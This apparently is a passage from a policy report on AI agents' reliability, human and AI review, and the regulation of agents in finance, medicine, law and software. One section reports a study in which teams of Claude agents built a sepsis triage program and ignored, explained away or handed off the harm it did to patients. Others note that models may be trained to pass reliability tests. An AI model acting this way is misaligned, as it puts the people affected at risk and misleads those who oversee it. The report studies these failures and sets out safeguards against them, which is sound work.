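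The medical experiments probably understate this problem, because their advice was wrong in 30% to 50% of the cases that tested it. An agent that a clinic would consider using is wrong much less often, which could make reviewers less alert and cancel some of the gain in accuracy. A good confidence signal counters this by concentrating errors in the flagged cases. In the original example, 15% of flagged cases contain an error, compared with 5% of all cases.

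A well-written explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing to the reviewer. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect advice. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would commit new crimes. Showing them analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice. Explanations therefore don't always do harm, but a company can't rely on them as a safeguard.

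*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that the fluent, confident language of generative models may worsen automation bias, but none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly. There is better evidence that difficulty of checking matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Citing the relevant page of a contract makes an agent's answer easier to check, but adding paragraphs of reasoning may only give the reviewer more to read.

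### What helps reviewers

Citing evidence that a reviewer can check quickly is one of the best-supported practices. In the default judgment study, the assistant helped most with requirements that take a lot of searching through documents, where it reduced errors by up to 62%. But citations don't show what an agent left out, so a lawyer who has to verify a brief before signing it still has to look for missing authorities.

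Warnings about particular cases can help too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating derived from three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The design can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The light also depends on the other models noticing the error, so it could show green on a case that misleads all of them.

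Another approach is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the agent's. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that measures of this kind reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people disliked the ones that worked best. These measures also take time, so a clinic might use them for decisions about blood thinners but not vitamins.

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting mistakes in AI advice, as *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes. A bank could add 20 loan memos, each with a wrong earnings figure, to the review queue and withdraw them before anyone acts on them. If reviewers caught 14, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, though with so few memos the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Such drills would also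 expose reviewers to errors more often. Without some measurement of this kind, the tiers in the OCC's framework, which depend partly on how closely people oversee a system, may give credit for oversight that catches very few errors.

### AI reviewers

A second model costs much less than a person and doesn't get tired. Whether it catches the first model's errors depends on how accurate it is and how often the two make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, describe this with a formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept a false claim at the rate

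p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose an agent accepts 10% of false claims and its reviewer accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%. In the worst case, the agent accepts every false claim that the reviewer accepts, and the rate is 5%.

AI models' errors are often correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In one set of test results from that study, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time (Song, 2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models that write out their judgements also repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind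 of AI judge.

Choosing a reviewer from another developer is of little use if that reviewer is also less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models using simple classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both classified a false claim as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, this rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

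Song's experiment on software, tutorials and presentation scripts had a similar result. It used 30 documents with 150 planted errors, all written by one model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come as much from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer as from its being a different model. A small, cheap model from another developer did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

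Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model judges a statement and its opposite separately, such as "this claim is in time" and "this claim is out of time". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. If both accept only the false one, the check misses the error. This second result is more likely when both models have learned the same outdated deadline.

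#### Reviewing code with current models

Shen and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 code changes written by agents. All the changes had passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. The models could read the code and run their own tests. At low effort they accepted 65% to 78% of the wrong changes. At high effort they accepted 45% to 51%, with Claude Opus 5.5 accepting the fewest.

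For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checks, so accepting some of them was arguably correct. The study's lead author works for a company that makes a review tool. Still, a reviewer that stops even half of the wrong changes is a useful extra filter, as long as nobody treats its approval as proof that a change is correct.

AI reviewers do worst on conventions they can't infer from the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap year rule, in every run. It found bugs that depended on knowledge of a particular business field between 0% and 100% of the time. One function used the wrong method to estimate values between known interest rates. All five reviews questioned whether the data were in order, overlooked the method and declared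 the code correct. The experiments used only five functions each, but they fit the claim about unfamiliar cases well, because a second model that lacks the same fact is no better able to find the bug. Supplying a written specification would help more than adding another reviewer.

### Diffusion of responsibility

An agent that can detect a problem may still leave it for another agent to handle. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term they first used for bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in teams of Claude models.

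In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. It had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both requirements on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

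The teams' programs usually caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, and only about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from a team's results on another task.

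On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they discovered this, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across the models, the single agent's advantage over the team was 24 percentage points, which shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news task. A language model classified the agents' behaviour, which adds some uncertainty.

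Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, whether the agents reviewed one another, each had a dedicated reviewer or the manager reviewed everything. Instructions to look for safety problems during review did not reliably close it either. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the whole system's safety requirements and to name one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this restored the single agent's level of safety in all five models. The lead helped mainly by making sure that someone tested the program and fixed it, while the document seemed to make the agents more cautious in general.

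The study covers only Claude models, and a human team might respond differently. Its comparison of the safety lead with weaker arrangements is still useful for designing a review process. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably work, and neither did requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. The safety lead had both the duty to check the whole system and the power to correct it.

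## Where the rules of the four fields leave gaps

Payment caps, silent trials and trained reviewers protect people only if companies use them, and for many consequential uses of agents, no rule requires companies to do so. The reasons for these gaps and the possible remedies vary.

### Five kinds of gap

Some rules exclude agents. For example, SR 26-2, the US guidance on bank models, covers a conventional credit score but not an agent that replaces it. Regulators could close this gap by changing a definition.

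Other rules cover a product but not what an agent does with it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, covers the security of a gym's phone app but not an agent releasing an update that refunds members $4,900 instead of $49, so stricter security tests would not close this gap.

A third gap is that some guidance is not binding, such as the OCC's framework for bank examiners. Careful banks will probably adopt the controls it describes anyway, but careless banks, which need them more, can wait until an examiner objects under some other rule.

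In some cases nobody has to report failures. The American Bar Association's 2018 Formal Opinion 481 says that lawyers must tell a current client about a material error. But lawyers generally don't have to tell any authority that an agent gave a client bad advice, and a company that sells legal advice from an agent directly to the public may not have to tell even the client. The public therefore learns about AI errors in law mostly from court filings.

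Finally, it may be unclear who is responsible for the harm. In Utah, for example, courts have not yet decided whether the company behind the prescription agent bears the same responsibility as a doctor.

Several gaps can affect the same use of an agent. Even if US regulators extended SR 26-2 to agents, the guidance would still set no enforceable standards, and banks would still not have to report the applicants they wrongly refused.

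### Comparing the fields

The table describes US rules except where it names another country.

| | Finance | Clinical assessment | Law | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | None for lending agents | Needed for many medical devices, but not for exempt tools or general chatbots | None for tools sold to lawyers; England authorises firms that conduct lawsuits | None, except in products such as medical devices and cars |
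| Independent validation | Established practice for bank models, but the guidance omits agents | Outside review for many devices; otherwise the hospital decides | Not required | Not required, though colleagues often review code |
| Named responsible person | A supervisor at a broker; a senior manager at larger UK banks | The clinician who signs; unclear when an agent acts alone | The lawyer or party who signs a filing | Usually only the company |
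| Incident reporting | Serious computer incidents, but not wrong loan decisions | Deaths and serious injuries linked to devices | No general duty; courts publish some errors | In the EU, security problems in products |
| Reversibility | A bank can reconsider a refusal but may not recover a payment | Often impossible once a patient is injured | Courts allow many corrections, but rarely a missed limitation deadline | Easy for code, harder for deleted data and payments |
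| Time before an error is known | Seconds in trading, years in lending | Days to years | Weeks for a filing; perhaps never for advice | Minutes for a crash, months for a silent fault |

Medicine, software and law each take an approach that suits the typical error in their field. Rules that apply before an agent is used are strictest in medicine, where errors can be irreversible, and weakest in software, where a team can usually restore the old version. Law relies on a lawyer's signature and on an opponent who looks for mistakes.

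The rules leave gaps where an error is unlike those typical of its field. Deleting a customer database is as irreversible as many medical errors, but a developer needs no more permission to do it than to move a button. No opposing party checks private legal advice, yet the rules for it are much like those for a court filing and apply only after someone complains. A wrongly refused borrower or a patient whose illness an agent missed may never learn of the error. Rules that apply after the harm therefore work poorly for the legal client, the borrower and the patient, but not for the database's owner, who will notice the loss within minutes.

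### What one field could borrow from another

Medicine's reporting requirement is the most useful of its rules for the other fields to adopt. A device maker must tell the regulator about a serious injury even if the patient never sues. Sellers of legal agents could report missed deadlines, and lenders could report any fault that led to a batch of wrong decisions.

Banks keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the builders test them. A hospital or law firm could do the same for its agents. Software teams could adopt an equivalent of the lawyer's signature by naming a person who answers for each irreversible change. A signature helps only if the signer checks the work, which lawyers sanctioned by courts for invented citations had failed to do.

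A named person also needs a defined job. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how developers who follow the EU's code for general-purpose models should divide responsibility for severe, large-scale risks. The code separates four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and requires developers to give the people in them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not apply to a bank's loan agent, but a bank could divide responsibility the same way, so that the manager who benefits when the agent approves more loans is not the person who confirms that its decisions are sound.

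Staged release is harder to transfer. Suppose an agent misses a serious diagnosis in 1 of every 500 patients, and a clinic with 10,000 patients a month tries it on 5% of them. In the first month the agent sees 500 patients and misses about one diagnosis. Nobody notices, so the clinic switches all its patients to the agent. If the missed diagnosis comes to light six months later, the agent has by then seen another 60,000 patients and missed about

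60,000 / 500 = 120

more diagnoses. A website with an obvious fault at the same rate would show it within minutes, and the team could restore the old code. The clinic can switch off its agent just as quickly, but that does not give 121 patients their lost months of treatment. It would need a much longer trial, or a doctor who independently assesses the same patients during it.

### The EU AI Act

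The EU's AI Act sets common duties for providers and deployers of AI systems it classes as "high-risk" in several fields. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must manage risks, keep technical records, build in automatic logging and make the systems appropriately accurate and robust. They must also design the systems so that a person can oversee them and remain aware of automation bias. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

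A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or because its purpose is listed in the act's Annex III. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to read that list. The act and the guidelines together lead to the following results for the four fields.

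| Use of an AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person for a mortgage or ordinary consumer loan | Yes |
| Assessing only companies for loans | No |
| Paying invoices or trading shares | No |
| Diagnosis by a medical device that needs an outside assessment | Yes |
| Deciding which emergency patients to treat first | Yes |
| Drafting a court's decision | Yes |
| Research and drafting for a party or its lawyer | No |
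| Writing and releasing ordinary business software | No |

The draft excludes company loans even if the owner personally guarantees them, because the company is the main beneficiary. The high-risk rules therefore don't cover an agent that drafts underwriting memos for business loans, although a wrong refusal could close the business. The draft also excludes holiday loans, margin credit for buying securities, and systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud.

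In law, an agent that finds precedents and suggests how they apply to the facts is high-risk if its provider intends it for judges, but not if it is intended for lawyers. This distinction has some justification, because a judge's decision binds people, whereas an opponent can challenge a lawyer's argument in court. But it doesn't protect a client who relies on the lawyer's advice outside court.

The list does not include software releases as a category. It could still cover an agent that serves as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, or an agent-written program that scores borrowers.

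Under the general principles in the Commission's draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to approve the output, although human involvement can help show that a system does only narrow or preparatory work. The US exemption for medical decision support, by contrast, depends on whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. The Commission's approach fits better with the evidence that reviewers miss many errors.

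The draft also treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A lender could not avoid the rules by having one agent read bank statements, another estimate income and a third recommend approval.

#### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and help for judges, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. The main reasons given in the regulation are missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Most of the act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026 or earlier.

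A system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A company that launches a credit-scoring agent in November 2027 could keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Agents rarely stay the same for long, and replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change. But the exemption gives companies a reason to put off redesigning an old agent that needs it.

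Among the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment before use, so the provider of a credit-scoring agent will assess its own product. Providers that follow official technical standards are presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have now published one of the requested standards, which covers how an organisation manages quality. The rest are still in development.

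### The EU Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after harm. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market from that date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported less than four months before the deadline that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Until a country puts the directive into national law, people there generally can't enforce it against a private company.

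The European Union's 1985 product liability directive left it unclear whether software counted as a product. Its replacement, the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), covers software and AI systems, whether they run on the buyer's computer or in the cloud. It treats AI developers as manufacturers, which are liable without fault, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the developer was careless.

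Proving a defect in a language model could still be very difficult, so the directive shifts some of the burden of proof. Once a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company does not, the court must presume a defect. Under certain conditions, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer remains responsible for updates it controls, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's product can become liable as its manufacturer.

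Only some losses count:

- A patient who bleeds because of a defective prescription agent can claim for the injury, including medically recognised psychological harm.
- A person whose family photos an agent deletes can claim the cost of recovering them, but a company that loses its customer records can't, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.
- A borrower who misses out on a loan and a client who misses a court deadline usually suffer only "pure economic loss", which is not enough for a claim. Nor is discrimination or a breach of privacy on its own.

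The directive therefore helps most in medicine, which already has the strictest rules before use, and least in lending and law.

The directive could also limit medical claims, because it says that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice applied the same idea under the old law. A newspaper column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the printed newspaper was not a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether an agent's wrong diagnosis is more like bad advice in a column or a malfunction in a machine. The directive expressly covers AI systems, which favours the second view, especially if the agent also orders the treatment.

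For other losses, people have to rely on contracts, negligence and other national law. As Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* explains, liability for AI still depends largely on national rules. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Companies and their agents in court

Ordinary law can already hold a company to what its software tells a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page saying that the airline did not give such discounts after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the discount.

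In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and was liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal took to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It also held that customers need not check one part of a company's website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

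The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. The error was also unusually clear because Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, the airline's own page contradicted it, and the loss was the difference between two fares. An applicant refused a loan usually has no comparable record of what the agent did.

Later cases have begun to deal with actions as well as statements. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that screening software sold to employers discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that the software company had acted as the employers' legal agent, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. The judge did not decide whether discrimination had occurred. If the theory succeeds, a company that sells a bank an AI agent for lending could be liable alongside the bank.

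*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an AI agent that shops for its users. In March 2026 another federal judge in California issued a preliminary order barring the agent from password-protected Amazon accounts. The agent had its users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order later that month. The dispute is about access, so it doesn't settle who pays when an agent with permission buys the wrong thing.

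The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly all US states have adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed it. A company can therefore be bound by its agent's bad purchase. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's agent can sometimes cancel, but only if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The Act doesn't cover whether the agent exercised good judgement.

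### Standards for agents

Courts and buyers could use standards to judge what counts as reasonable care. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including its policies, risk assessments and audits. A certificate shows that an auditor found such a management system in place, but it does not show that a particular agent gives correct answers.

Newer work deals with agents directly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It focuses on security, how agents identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do, and how they work with one another's software. Such standards might have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but they would not help an agent choose the right earnings figure.

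Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, is broader. It advises organisations to limit each agent's access and autonomy, decide which actions need a person's approval, test agents before use and monitor them afterwards. It also warns about automation bias. Companies can ignore it without penalty, so it has the same weakness as the OCC's framework.

The EU's 2026 amendments show how unsettled the regulation of AI agents is. They list codes for the types of AI that an outside assessor is competent to examine. Agents have no code of their own, and "Agentic AI" is in a residual category for emerging technologies that no other code covers.

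### What insurers exclude

A person can win in court and still go unpaid if the company has neither money nor insurance. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that each insurer can choose to add. One, CG 40 47, stops a business's general liability policy from covering injury, property damage and certain other harms arising from generative AI. A narrower version, CG 40 48, excludes only "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.

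General liability policies seldom cover purely financial losses, but professional liability policies do. For professional liability policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion, which applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI. A law firm whose policy has this clause could lose its cover for a missed deadline because an agent had calculated the date, even if a lawyer had checked it.

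Insurers have two good reasons for caution. They lack data on rare failures. If an agent makes 100,000 decisions a year and one in 10,000 causes a loss of $20,000, the expected cost is

100,000 × 0.0001 × $20,000 = $200,000 a year.

If the true rate is one in 1,000, the cost is $2 million. Telling the two rates apart takes thousands of realistic trials, which few companies have run.

The other reason is that many customers may use the same model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could bear a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not one AI fault that caused losses at 10,000 companies at once. Car insurance works because most drivers crash independently, whereas a bad model update could reach every customer on the same day.

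In 2025 the Toronto company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer first has to assess how well the tool works, so such cover could give companies a financial reason to measure reliability. But if an insurer declines to cover a risky agent, companies can still use it unless the law requires insurance. Utah's pilots require it for companies that don't set aside their own funds.

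### Sector rules or common duties?

#### The case for sector rules and liability

One view is that regulators should fill specific gaps, for example by bringing agents into model risk guidance, and leave the rest to the courts. Banking supervisors know how loans fail, medical regulators know which drugs are dangerous, and their rules apply whether a person or a machine makes the mistake. *Moffatt* supports this view, because the tribunal needed no new law to reject Air Canada's argument.

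The EU's experience strengthens the argument. Lawmakers set common duties before the standards for meeting them existed, then had to postpone the duties. The amendments that postponed them also moved machinery to a sector-specific approach and let the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where product law, including the law on medical devices, gives equal protection. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the act overregulates high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem.

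The main weakness of relying on liability is that it requires a victim who discovers the error, can prove it and finds it worth suing. Suppose a wrong loan refusal costs an applicant $1,000. If one victim in ten discovers the error, one in five of those sues and half of those win, the lender pays on average

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $10

for each wrong refusal. The threat of lawsuits then gives it no reason to spend more than $10 to prevent one. Class actions and lawsuits by regulators can raise the figure, but they too depend on somebody finding the pattern.

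#### The case for common duties

A duty to keep logs in all four fields would help prove what an agent did. A useful log would record what the agent read, which tools it used, which version of the model it ran and who approved the action. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months is enough for most court filings and software crashes but far too short for a loan that defaults in its third year, so the period should depend on how long errors take to appear.

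A common duty to report incidents would reveal faults that affect several fields. Suppose a model update makes agents confuse the day and the month in dates. A lender notices a few strange repayment schedules, a clinic renews some prescriptions early and a law firm misses a deadline. Each sees only its own mistake, but an authority that received all three reports could warn everyone who uses the model. The AI Act's reporting duty is too narrow for this because it covers only high-risk systems and defines a "serious incident" as death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. The strange repayment schedules would probably not qualify.

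Minimum reliability tests are the most ambitious proposal. Before an agent could act alone, the company would have to show how consistently it succeeds, how well it detects its own errors and how often it causes severe harm.

The best objection is that no common test would be a good measure of reliability in all four fields. An agent that handles airline refunds consistently may still renew the wrong drug for a patient with kidney disease. Developers might also train their models to pass the test, as the history of SWE-bench Verified suggests, and reviewers could check an agent's work less carefully once it had an official certificate. A small clinic would have to pay for a test that gave it little information about how the agent would perform with its own patients.

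The objection is much stronger against a common pass mark than against logging and reporting, which don't require a bank and a hospital to measure the same thing. Reporting needs a high threshold, or authorities would receive too many reports of trivial mistakes. It also needs some protection for those who report, because a company that expects a lawsuit will describe as little as it can. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System is a model for this. Since 1976, pilots and others have used it to report unsafe events confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and in many cases they avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation.

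Testing could follow a similar compromise, with a common duty to test and publish the results but a different test for each use. The AI Act partly does this for high-risk systems. It requires providers to state their system's accuracy and how they measured it, but does not set a minimum figure for every field. If test results were published, a clinic could check whether a company had tested its agent on patients with kidney disease, and refuse to buy it if not.
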